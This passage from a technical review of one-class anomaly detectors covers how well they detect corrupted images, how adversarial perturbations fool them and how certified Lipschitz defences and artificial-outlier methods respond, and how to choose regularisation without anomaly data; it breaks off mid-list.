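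The blurred pair therefore looks more normal than the clean one, and a detector that flags only high scores will miss it. Real autoencoders are more complicated, but they too can rebuild a smooth image more accurately than a detailed one. Distance from a centre has the same weakness when damage makes the embeddings vary less than usual.

The figures from Lee and colleagues differ from this pattern, as blur was generally easier to detect than noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the Mahalanobis method averaged 96.6% over the five types of blur and 94.5% over the four types of noise. On the traffic signs, it scored 78.6% for Gaussian blur, 77.0% for lens blur and 62.9% for noise, and the gradient method also scored higher on blur. The lightest level of CIFAR-10-C is a slight exception, where the Mahalanobis method scored about 88% on Gaussian and defocus blur and between 89% and 91% on the types of noise.

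These results do not show how well one-class classifiers detect corrupted inputs. The gradient detector was trained on corrupted examples, so it could learn that unusually smooth images are suspicious. Lee and colleagues note that the Mahalanobis method also needs tuning for each kind of attack, and they may have tuned it for each corruption too. A detector trained only on normal data has no corrupted examples to learn from, but its operator can set a lower threshold as well as an upper one and flag inputs with unusually low scores. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator could set each threshold to flag 2.5% of normal inputs, though the detector would then miss some abnormal inputs with moderately high scores.

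### Images of pure noise

*A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats noise as its own kind of anomaly, alongside unfamiliar natural images and images altered by an attacker. Noise here means images that never showed anything. Some consist of random pixel values. Others are "fooling images", which a program evolves until a network assigns them to a known class with at least 99.9% confidence, although a person sees no object in them.

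The framework fits SVDD spheres to embeddings from a trained classifier. Each class has two spheres, one at an early layer and one at the layer just before the class probabilities. The classifier predicts a class for each new image, and the detector scores the image against that class's two spheres, rescales both scores to a common range, and averages them. Each class also has its own threshold. Separate spheres exclude the gaps between classes, which a single large boundary can include.

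The table shows the share of noise images that each method detected when it flagged 5% of normal images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network and noise | Confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis | SVDD at two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Gaussian | 7.8% | 58.4% | 97.4% | 100% |
| VGG-16, uniform | 49.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| VGG-16, fooling images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.2% |
| ResNet, Gaussian | 30.2% | 58.5% | 33.7% | 100% |
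| ResNet, uniform | 24.6% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 100% |
| ResNet, fooling images | 0% | 0% | 16.8% | 100% |

Confidence misses the fooling images because their makers selected them for high confidence. SVDD's success on them shows that embeddings can look abnormal even when the output does not. But these images, like the noise images that Abdelzad and colleagues used, do not resemble damaged photographs. The Gaussian noise images have values drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then clipped to the range 0 to 1, so about 62% of the values are exactly 0 or 1.

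Zhao and colleagues also changed the regularisation strength, raising ν from 0.001 in the early-layer OCSVM of Abdelzad and colleagues to 0.1. They argued that a small ν makes the sphere large enough to include anomalies close to the normal data. Their detector found more unfamiliar images than the older method in 15 of 18 comparisons. In one of the others, it found 68% of house-number images, while the older method found 87%. They also split the data by class and added a second layer, so these comparisons do not show how much the change in ν contributed.

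### Finding defects and unfamiliar objects in damaged images

Corruption can also make a detector miss the anomalies it was built to find. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, with one class as the normal data and the others as anomalies. Averaged over eight normal classes, the AUROC was 0.966 on uncorrupted images. It fell to 0.947 with changes in brightness, 0.906 with Gaussian blur, 0.799 with changes in contrast and 0.741 with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Brightness changes lowered the AUROC least of these four, though they were the hardest for the Mahalanobis method to detect on CIFAR-10-C.

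Results on video are similar. *Decoupled Appearance and Motion Learning for Efficient Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Video* (2020) trained a detector on ordinary footage and darkened the test frames or added rain. The detector found unusual events less reliably as the darkening or rain increased, although scores computed from a learned representation were less affected than scores from raw pixels.

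Changes in lighting are a practical problem in factories because an inspection system should flag scratched products but ignore dim lighting. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) collected more than 8,000 images of eight inspection tasks for *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, partly because detectors' scores on older tests had become nearly indistinguishable. The training images are all defect-free, and the test images may have lighting that never occurs in training.

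The main metric, AU-PRO, measures how well a detector locates defects. At a given threshold, it finds the share of each defect's pixels that the detector flags and averages these shares over all defects. It then averages the results over thresholds, up to a chosen false-alarm rate for pixels. Heckler-Kram and colleagues found that the leading methods scored below 0.60 on average.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) gives results for three detectors on the hidden test images, with pixel false alarms limited to 5%. PatchCore compares each patch of an image with stored patches of normal images. EfficientAD trains a small network to imitate a larger one on normal images and looks for places where their outputs differ. INP-Former summarises the normal-looking content of the test image in a few prototypes, then tries to rebuild the image's features from them.

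| Detector | Image size | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 256 × 256 | 0.288 | 0.260 | 10% |
| PatchCore | 512 × 512 | 0.419 | 0.358 | 15% |
| EfficientAD | 256 × 256 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 38% |
| EfficientAD | 512 × 512 | 0.400 | 0.253 | 37% |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 × 392 | 0.371 | 0.340 | 9% |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 × 392 | 0.345 | 0.285 | 18% |

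*SuperAD* (2025) reports an even larger loss, 51%, for the detector MSFlow. EfficientAD and PatchCore perform similarly under regular lighting at the larger size, so a test with constant lighting would not have shown how differently a lighting change affects them.

Mixing the lighting conditions makes the test harder in a way that can't be seen by testing each condition separately. Suppose that under regular lighting two normal products score 1 and 2 and two defective ones score 3 and 4. If darkness adds 3 to every score, the AUROC is still 1 within each lighting condition. But a threshold of 2.5, chosen under regular lighting, flags every dark image, and the AUROC over all eight images is 0.78.

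Liang and Osorio Rivera also tested INP-Former on the public images, scoring each lighting condition separately. Overexposure had little effect, while underexposure reduced the AUROC by 0.026 with one prototype and 0.040 with six. Dark images may contain less evidence of a defect.

The number of prototypes works somewhat like a regularisation setting, because fewer prototypes leave less information for rebuilding the features. This is an interpretation of their experiment, not its stated purpose. On the original MVTec AD, six prototypes did better than one, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.984. On MVTec AD 2, one did better, with 0.658 against 0.634. The effect of one lighting change depended on the measure:

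| Prototypes | Loss of AUROC for whole images | Loss of AU-PRO for locating defects |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Six | 0.017 | 0.093 |

The simpler model became worse at identifying defective products, while the more flexible one became worse at locating the defects. These differences are uncertain because the figures come from one training run and only 4 to 12 normal images per product and condition.

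INP-Former may also be poorly suited to detecting corruption itself. It takes its prototypes from the test image on the assumption that most of that image is normal. If the whole image is blurred, the prototypes may describe blurred content, and the detector could rebuild the image with little error. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that larger defects scored higher, contrary to their expectation, but they did not test damage covering the entire image.

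### Regularising the monitored model

A detector that uses embeddings depends on how the monitored model was trained, and two studies examine this dependence in multi-class classifiers. Mitros and Mac Namee (2021), in *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection*, trained image classifiers with different regularisers and used the uncertainty of their outputs to detect unfamiliar images. The regularisers included Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and averages several predictions, and a penalty that discourages the network from giving unfamiliar training images the same confidence as normal ones. The penalty requires a sample of unfamiliar images, which one-class training does not use.

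| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 classifier shown scenes (LSUN) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 classifier shown CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither regulariser | 0.888 | 0.783 | 77.4% |
| Dropout | 0.920 | 0.807 | 78.4% |
| Penalty | 0.931 | 0.740 | 72.8% |
| Penalty and dropout | 0.936 | 0.683 | 64.0% |

Mitros and Mac Namee conclude that regularisation helps overall but that stronger regularisation might worsen detection. "Stronger" here means adding a second regulariser, since the table does not vary a single λ. Detection improved with each added regulariser for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The CIFAR-100 classifier improved with dropout alone but got much worse with both regularisers. Its accuracy also fell, which suggests that it could no longer fit its 100 classes well.

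They also used CIFAR-10-C, but only to measure how often the classifier mislabelled corrupted images. Dropout reduced that error by a quarter. They did not test whether dropout made the corruption easier or harder to detect.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. They tested 21 detectors on each version using eight datasets, most of which showed unfamiliar objects, textures or symbols. One group of synthetic images imitated problems such as sensor failures.

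Average detection improved as classification accuracy rose towards the 76.2% of the standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose. The correlation there was only −0.08, but the same rise and fall appeared in every group of test images, including the synthetic ones.

Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to aggressive regularisation, such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its outputs, so normal and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Detectors that rely on the outputs or on particular patterns of activation declined most, while those based on the geometry or statistics of the features were more stable.

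This last result is the most relevant to a one-class classifier on embeddings, which also relies on geometry. It suggests that the training method would affect such a detector less than it affects a confidence score, but neither study fitted an OCSVM or SVDD to the differently trained models. Their results also do not help to choose ν or the kernel width, because regularising the classifier changes the embeddings themselves rather than the boundary the detector draws around them.

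Stronger regularisation could make corrupted inputs much harder to detect. Suppose noise moves a one-dimensional embedding by three standard deviations of the normal data. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then catches 91% of the noisy images. If stronger regularisation makes the classifier less sensitive to noise and the shift shrinks to half a standard deviation, the same detector catches only 13%. The classifier would probably also make fewer mistakes on those images, so not every miss would matter. This is an inference from a simple model, not a measured result.

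In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested whether neural collapse could predict which detectors work well. In neural collapse, the embeddings of each class's training images converge towards a separate point. Unlike the collapse of a one-class network, this keeps the classes apart. Detectors based on class centres or boundaries did better when neural collapse was strong, and those based on gradients or on the shape of the data did better when it was weak. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used these measurements to choose detectors for a new network without using any anomalies. On average, the chosen detectors' shortfall from the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the best single detector for all cases.

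In work by Harun and colleagues, stronger neural collapse improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs but made networks worse at handling them. The two aims can therefore conflict in the monitored model too. An operator who retrains it with heavier regularisation should refit the boundary and retest the choice of detector.

### Should harmless damage set off the alarm?

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with an input that is damaged but still usable. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) counts such inputs as normal. It trains a detector on clean, blurred and shifted images of the digit 3 from MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST. The test images are striped, altered in brightness or reduced to edges, and none of these corruptions occurs in training. The detector has to accept every 3, however damaged, and flag every 8. Lee and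 colleagues instead want their detector to flag any damaged image in CIFAR-10-C, even if the classifier still labels it correctly.

The argument for tolerating some corruption is that if the guarded model still works, an alarm wastes somebody's time and makes the next one easier to ignore. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) shows how easily irrelevant changes impair detectors. When the plain backgrounds of MVTec AD photographs were replaced with random textures and the products left untouched, the performance of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

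One argument for flagging lightly damaged inputs is that nobody knows, when an input arrives, whether the damage is harmless. The same slight blur may have no effect on how a model classifies one photograph but make it mistake a Persian cat for a toy poodle in another. Light damage can also be an early sign of a worsening fault, such as a camera seal that has begun to leak. Finally, a model's tested accuracy applies to the conditions of the test, so an operator may want to know when those conditions no longer hold.

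An alternative to detecting corrupted inputs is to flag the classifier's probable mistakes. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) tested how well a learned measure of uncertainty separates a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on corrupted images. The AUROC was about 0.82 under defocus blur and 0.72 under changes in contrast, but only about 0.60 under Gaussian noise. The method is therefore poor at identifying mistakes on noisy images, although the noise itself can be easy to detect.

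In some cases, changing the threshold resolves the disagreement. If clean images score 1, harmlessly damaged ones 3 and harmfully damaged ones 6, a threshold of 2 flags all damage and a threshold of 4 flags only the harmful kind. But if low contrast does no harm and scores 6, while a slight blur causes errors and scores 3, a threshold of 4 flags only the harmless low-contrast images. Any threshold low enough to flag the blurred images also flags the low-contrast ones. Changing the regularisation strength would help only if it reversed the order of the two scores.

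An operator can check for this before deployment by corrupting held-out images to increasing degrees and recording the anomaly score and the guarded model's error rate at each level. If the two rise together, the monitor can use a low threshold to schedule a camera inspection and a high one to stop the system from using the image. If they do not, the operator can add examples of the harmless change to the normal data, as the MNIST-C experiment did with blur and shifts, but the detector may then also accept harmful damage that looks similar.

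## Does the detector withstand deliberate changes to the input?

An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can choose the small change that moves the score furthest, whereas accidental faults such as blur occur regardless of the detector's scoring method.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image, where the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the score by only about 0.006, because most of the small effects cancel. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by 0.31. Both altered images are equally close to the original, but only the second can cross a threshold 0.2 away. The attacker's advantage over chance grows with the square root of the number of values in the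 image. Real networks often behave much like weighted sums when the input changes only slightly.

An attacker may want to disguise an anomaly as normal or set off false alarms. Published tests usually do both at once, lowering the anomaly scores of anomalous inputs and raising those of normal ones. The AUROC can then fall far below 0.5, because anomalies now tend to score lower than normal inputs.

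### Defences borrowed from classifiers

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attacked autoencoders trained on a single class and tried five defences designed for ordinary classifiers. The best known is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by an attack. The table shows AUROC on clean images and under a strong iterative attack.

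| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean images | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.667 |
| No defence, attacked | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.145 | 0.053 |
| Best of the five borrowed defences, attacked | 0.504 | 0.475 | 0.147 | 0.092 |
| PrincipaLS, attacked | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 | 0.243 |
| PrincipaLS, clean images | 0.973 | 0.909 | 0.577 | 0.638 |

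The borrowed defences improved the results, but even the best did no better than chance. One likely reason is that a one-class training set contains no anomalies, so the defences can train the network on normal images altered to look anomalous but not on anomalies altered to look normal.

Lo and colleagues' remedy, PrincipaLS, restricts an autoencoder's latent space, the compressed code from which it rebuilds an image. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each position in the image. PrincipaLS replaces every list with a multiple of one fixed list, which leaves a single number per position. It then describes this map of numbers as a mixture of eight fixed maps. During training, it learns the list and the maps from normal data using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. An attacker can therefore influence only the eight mixing proportions. The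 decoder tends to turn whatever it receives into a normal image, so a disguised anomaly still has a large reconstruction error.

Such a tight code would hardly work for a classifier, which has to tell many classes apart, but a one-class detector only needs to keep what normal images have in common. Without adversarial training, PrincipaLS slightly raised the clean AUROC, for example from 0.550 to 0.578 on CIFAR-10. The version in the table combines PrincipaLS with adversarial training, and its clean AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.029 lower than with no defence.

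Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically against PrincipaLS, and neither was stronger than the general one. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the defence would withstand attacks they did not try. Even with the defence, the detector ranked attacked images worse than chance on CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD.

### A score that cannot change faster than its input

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, offer a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Their method, OCSDF, gives each input a normality score f(x), which is high for normal inputs. The network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that for any two inputs x and z,

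|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖.

The score cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. This holds because each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing the distances between them. Between layers, the network sorts small groups of values, which cannot increase distances either.

The ideal score is the signed distance to the edge of the normal region, positive inside and negative outside. If normal readings fill the range from 0 to 4, the signed distance is 2 at a reading of 2, zero at 4 and −2 at 6. Nobody knows the true edge in advance, so Béthune and colleagues turn the task into a two-class problem with generated negatives. For an input with label y, +1 for normal and −1 for a negative, the loss is

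β max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

The first term penalises scores that are on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of it. The second rewards scores for being far from zero on the right side. In an ordinary network, the second term would push the scores towards infinity, but in a 1-Lipschitz network the score can rise by at most 1 for each unit of distance from the edge, so it cannot exceed that distance.

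Béthune and colleagues prove that this happens if the negatives fill the space around the normal data except for a gap of 2m. The best f is then the signed distance plus m. With m = 0.1 in the example, the scores are 2.1 at a reading of 2, 0.1 at 4, −0.1 at 4.2 and −1.9 at 6. Their paper writes β as λ, but a larger value penalises training errors more heavily, so it works more like C in SVDD.

The negatives start as random points in the space of all possible inputs. A random image is noise, far from any photograph, so it gives little information about where the boundary should lie. The method therefore moves each point a random fraction of the distance towards the network's current boundary, trains the network against the moved points, and repeats both steps with the improved network. DROCC also generates difficult negatives, but it starts from normal examples and places the negatives at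 a chosen radius around them.

In the image experiments, each round updated the network only a few times. This saves computing time, but the proof that the network learns the signed distance no longer applies. The limit on the score's slope still holds regardless of how well training went, because it comes from the network's design.

### From a score margin to a guaranteed radius

Suppose a faulty input has a normality score of −0.6 and the detector accepts scores above zero. The attacker has to raise the score by 0.6, so no change shorter than 0.6 can succeed. More generally, if the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, then

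guaranteed radius = score margin / L.

L may be very large in an ordinary network. Béthune and colleagues trained one on simple two-dimensional datasets and found slopes of at least 27 on the easiest and 1,421 on the hardest. With a slope of 1,421, the radius guaranteed by a margin of 0.6 is at most about 0.0004.

The same reasoning gives a certified AUROC, a lower limit on the AUROC under any attack that moves each input by at most ε. Such an attack can lower a normal input's score by at most ε and raise an anomaly's by at most ε, so a correctly ranked pair is safe if its scores differ by more than 2ε. Suppose three normal inputs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and two anomalies score 0.3 and −0.4. The clean AUROC is 5/6. At ε = 0.15, four correctly ranked pairs differ by more than 0.3, so the certified AUROC is 4/6. At ε = 0.35, it is 2/6. The calculation uses only the clean scores, so it doesn't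 require running an attack.

The next table compares certified results with those of an actual attack. The attack gives an upper limit on worst-case performance, because a stronger attack might reduce performance further.

| Length of change | Deep SVDD attacked, MNIST | OCSDF attacked, MNIST | OCSDF certified, MNIST | Deep SVDD attacked, CIFAR-10 | OCSDF attacked, CIFAR-10 | OCSDF certified, CIFAR-10 |
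|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.648 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 0.03 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.544 | 0.590 | 0.531 |
| 0.06 | 0.897 | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.465 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| 0.14 | 0.882 | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.284 | 0.567 | 0.384 |
| 0.28 | 0.845 | 0.898 | 0.575 | 0.092 | 0.539 | 0.225 |
| 1.00 | 0.619 | 0.682 | – | 0.001 | 0.398 | – |

On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.28 almost completely reversed Deep SVDD's ranking but hardly altered OCSDF's. (OCSDF's figures under attack come from a single run, which probably explains why two of them are higher than the clean average.) But OCSDF started only slightly above chance, and its certified AUROC was already below 0.5 for changes of length 0.06, so the guarantee is close to worthless on these photographs, although it is useful on handwritten digits.

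OCSDF's clean AUROC was 0.074 lower than Deep SVDD's on CIFAR-10 and about the same on MNIST. The two methods differ in much more than the Lipschitz limit, so this gap only roughly measures how much the limit lowers AUROC. On larger photographs, with cats as the normal class and dogs as anomalies, OCSDF's AUROC barely exceeded 0.55.

Part of the difficulty is that the theory requires a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, but in image networks the average slope rarely exceeded 0.3. An image one unit outside the normal region might score about −0.3, which certifies a radius of only 0.3.

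### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features, such as fine texture. These features help predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse them. If this were also true of one-class detectors, making them robust would mean giving up useful information.

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, tested the idea on a drone detector. They trained a small one-class network on features from one of three pretrained encoders. They then gave every image a random new label, drone or not, and altered the image until the detector agreed with that label. This made the label predictable from the altered non-robust features but not from the visible object. They trained a second detector on these images. If non-robust features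 carry useful information, this detector should predict the new labels of other altered images.

It did so almost perfectly with the smallest and largest encoders, MobileNetV3 and ResNet18, but no better than chance with the medium-sized EfficientNetB0 at the two larger attack strengths. The first EfficientNetB0 detector was still vulnerable, so at least some of its weakness came from features that were useless for the task. Removing such features need not reduce accuracy, which would fit the small improvement PrincipaLS gave on clean inputs.

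The evidence is limited to one normal class and three runs. Training also included birds and airliners as examples of anomalies, so the detectors were not strictly one-class. The larger attacks changed pixel values by up to a quarter or a half of their range, which is not subtle. At a strength of 4/255, the EfficientNetB0 result reversed and the second detector did better than chance.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

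*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed comparison. Its method, COBRA, creates artificial anomalies to make up for the lack of real ones in the training data. It distorts normal images heavily, for example with extreme blur, noise or rearranged pieces, and discards any result that a separate model still classifies as normal. It then trains on adversarially perturbed versions of both the normal and the distorted images. The loss pulls different versions of the same image together and pushes each image away from its distorted copy.

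The table gives AUROC averaged over ten image datasets, and separately for MVTec AD. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 in small images and 2/255 in large ones. ZARND, from *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), compares a new image's features with those of its nearest normal examples.

| Method | Ten datasets, clean | Ten datasets, attacked | MVTec AD, clean | MVTec AD, attacked |
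|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformaly | 0.881 | 0.041 | 0.885 | 0.022 |
| PatchCore | 0.759 | 0.031 | 0.991 | 0.072 |
| OCSDF | 0.645 | 0.297 | 0.587 | 0.070 |
| PrincipaLS | 0.658 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.244 |
| ZARND | 0.804 | 0.397 | 0.716 | 0.301 |
| COBRA | 0.841 | 0.658 | 0.891 | 0.751 |

PatchCore is one of the best detectors of manufacturing defects, but it has almost no resistance to attack. COBRA is the only method in the table whose average score under attack is above chance. Much of its robustness comes from its artificial anomalies. Removing them lowered the average under attack from 0.710 to 0.413 on four of the datasets. *RODEO* (2025) also reports that artificial outliers close to the normal data help adversarial training far more than distant ones.

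Robustness did have a price here. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without attacks, its clean average rose from 0.841 to 0.907.

In some tests, COBRA scored higher under attack than on clean images. Its AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.964 on MNIST and from 0.607 to 0.849 on the carpet images of MVTec AD. A perfect attack could never help the detector, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The attack must therefore have failed to find the most harmful changes in these cases, and the true worst-case AUROC may be lower than reported in other tests too.

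OCSDF's poor result is consistent with its certificate, which covers changes up to a certain total (Euclidean) length, whereas this attack limits the change to each value. Altering all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 makes a change of length 0.87, three times the largest that Béthune and colleagues certified. In a 512 × 512 colour image, altering every value by 2/255 makes a change of length about 7.

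In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that their anomaly score is Lipschitz-continuous without limiting the slope to 1. They train a network g on tables of normal data so that g(x) is close to −x, and use ‖g(x) + x‖ as the score. If g has a maximum slope of L, the score's slope is at most L + 1, but nothing in the training loss keeps L small. The guarantee could therefore be as weak as that of the ordinary network with a slope of 1,421.

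*ROAST* (2026) applies adversarial training to the OCSVM, Deep SVDD and other detectors of attacks on hospital patient data. It fixes the OCSVM's ν at 0.5, so its experiments do not show whether stronger regularisation makes a kernel detector harder to fool.

Detecting an attack on the guarded model is a different problem from withstanding an attack on the detector itself. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a detector achieved an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the attack, at recognising images altered to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker who also knows about the detector can try to fool both, and Lau and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and Wagner in which such attacks succeeded.

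### Is a Lipschitz limit a form of regularisation?

A Lipschitz limit regularises the detector by ruling out boundaries that depend on abrupt changes in the score. But the limit alone does not set the regularisation strength. A network with a limit of 2 can produce the same scores as one with a limit of 1, multiplied by two. This doubles every margin but leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. In OCSDF, the regularisation strength depends on the ratio of the margin m to the limit, much as the length of w matters only relative to ρ in an OCSVM.

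With the limit fixed at 1, a larger m means stronger regularisation, because the network can learn fewer distinct boundaries. Béthune and colleagues report that a larger m makes training faster and more stable, though in theory a small m is better for learning the distance accurately. Choosing m separately for each CIFAR-10 class raised the average clean AUROC from 0.574 to 0.621, but this used anomalies from the other classes. They report no attacked or certified results for the tuned detectors, so the effect of m on robustness is unknown.

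The gradient penalty in HRN discourages steep slopes at the training inputs, but the network may still be steep elsewhere. A 1-Lipschitz network's slope never exceeds 1, even at inputs unlike the training data. The smoothness bound for kernel methods also holds at every input, but its size depends on the result of training.

Most natural corruption is much larger than the changes that OCSDF certified, when both are measured by their length in a 32 × 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

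| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Largest change certified in the experiments | 0.28 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 | 0.22 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value rises by 10/255 | 2.2 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 10/255 | 2.2 |
| An 8 × 8 patch of dirt changes each value by 0.5 | 6.9 |

The guarantee makes small corruptions harder to detect, as the kernel bound does. A clean image that scores 0.3 above the threshold is certain to pass after the faintest noise in the table is added. For larger changes, the guarantee no longer determines the outcome. An exact signed distance might detect the stronger noise well, because noise almost always moves an image away from the region of clean photographs. Béthune and colleagues did not test this, and their networks only approximate the distance.

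They also acknowledge that this kind of distance often means little for images. A hairline crack that changes ten pixels by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.55, a quarter of the distance produced by a harmless brightness increase of 10/255. The Lipschitz limit therefore allows the score to change four times as much for the brighter image as for the cracked one.

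## How can the regularisation strength be chosen without anomalies?

Practitioners usually choose a classifier's settings by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train on the rest with each candidate setting, and keep the setting that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. If all the data is normal, the only errors they can count are false alarms, and a detector that accepts every input raises none. For an OCSVM with a Gaussian kernel, this procedure would favour a very small ν and a very wide kernel, even if the detector then missed many corrupted inputs.

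Resetting the threshold does not show which regularisation strength is best. Suppose a builder trains five detectors with different values of ν and sets each threshold to flag 5% of held-out normal inputs. All five now have the same false-alarm rate, so the builder cannot use the normal data to choose between them. The detectors can be compared fairly, because any remaining difference comes from how they rank inputs, but measuring that difference requires an assumption about the anomalies or the training data.

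### Setting ν from the contamination rate

The simplest method relies on the ν-property, which is that ν limits the share of training points outside the boundary. A practitioner inspects a random sample of the training data, counts the bad examples, and sets ν slightly above their share. If 6 of 200 images are bad, the estimate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%, so ν = 0.07 would be a cautious choice.

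This relies on the inspector recognising bad examples and on the detector leaving out those examples rather than unusual good ones, and neither is certain. A faint smear on a lens is easy to overlook, and in the idealised example with 200 training points, a tight cluster of errors stayed inside the boundary until ν reached twice the cluster's share of the data. The method also doesn't help choose the kernel width, and it gives little guidance on ν if the inspection finds no bad examples.

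### Measuring the accepted volume with artificial outliers

Tax and Duin generate artificial outliers, spread evenly around the normal data, and count how many the detector accepts. They choose ν and the kernel width s together by minimising

a × (support vectors / training points) + (1 − a) × (share of artificial outliers accepted).

The first fraction estimates the false-alarm rate. Removing a training point that is not a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so the detector would still accept that point if it were new. The second fraction estimates the volume of the accepted region. The weight *a* sets the importance of false alarms relative to misses, and in most of their tests the results hardly changed as *a* varied between 0.1 and 0.9.

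For the machine that reads about 0 when idle and 10 when running, a detector with a wide kernel might accept all readings from −1 to 11, and one with a narrower kernel only those from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11. If the artificial outliers are spread evenly from −4 to 14, the first detector accepts 67% of them and the second 22%. If both have the same false-alarm rate, the method picks the second detector, which, unlike the first, flags a reading of 5.

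Tax and Duin draw the outliers from the smallest sphere that contains the training data. In high dimensions, even a close-fitting shape is mostly empty. If the normal data fill a cube and the outliers come from a cube with edges 10% longer, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume of the smaller one in 10 dimensions, but about 14,000 times the volume in 100 dimensions. Of 100,000 artificial outliers in 100 dimensions, only about seven would fall inside the smaller cube.

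They tested the method by training SVDD on 400 small image patches of one texture and checking whether it rejected patches of another. The table shows the results for different numbers of features, along with the best of 12 combinations of settings chosen by hand.

| Features | False alarms | Misses | Average of the two | Average for the best hand-chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4.9% | 41.9% | 23.4% | 10.1% |
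| 35 | 3.0% | 40.0% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| 12 | 6.5% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |

With 160 features, almost no artificial outliers fell inside the boundary at any setting, so the method led to a very wide kernel, just as ordinary cross-validation would. Tax and Duin put the practical limit at about 30 dimensions, so anyone monitoring images would have to compress them heavily first.

*Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation* (2005) picks the detector with the smallest accepted volume at a fixed false-alarm rate, which keeps the threshold separate from the other settings. It limits computation by estimating the volume with a number of calls to the detector that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

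A better estimate of the volume helps only if real anomalies are spread evenly. On another pair of textures, Tax and Duin's detector accepted 99% of the foreign patches because they clustered tightly inside the region of the normal ones. Shrinking the accepted volume would also do little to exclude blurred images that lie among the sharp ones.

Detectors that estimate a density can also choose the regularisation strength by cross-validation, using the density they give to held-out normal inputs. A density must total 1 over the whole space, so a detector that spreads it too widely gives all of these inputs a low value. For example, a density spread evenly from 0 to 4 has a value of 0.25 in that range, while one spread evenly from 0 to 100 has a value of only 0.01. *Outlier Detection with One-class Kernel Fisher Discriminants* uses this kind of cross-validation, which works because its detector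 is related to a Gaussian density. An ordinary OCSVM's output is not a density with a fixed total, so this check does not apply to it directly.

### Narrowing the boundary until it becomes unreliable

Tax and Müller (2004), in *A Consistency-Based Model Selection for One-Class Classification*, select a detector without using artificial outliers. To find the most complex detector that the data can still support, they increase the complexity until the detector becomes inconsistent, meaning it rejects more held-out normal inputs than it should.

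An implementation in the R programming language, *R/consistent_ocsvm.R*, applies the idea to the OCSVM as follows.

1. Set ν to the intended false-alarm rate f.
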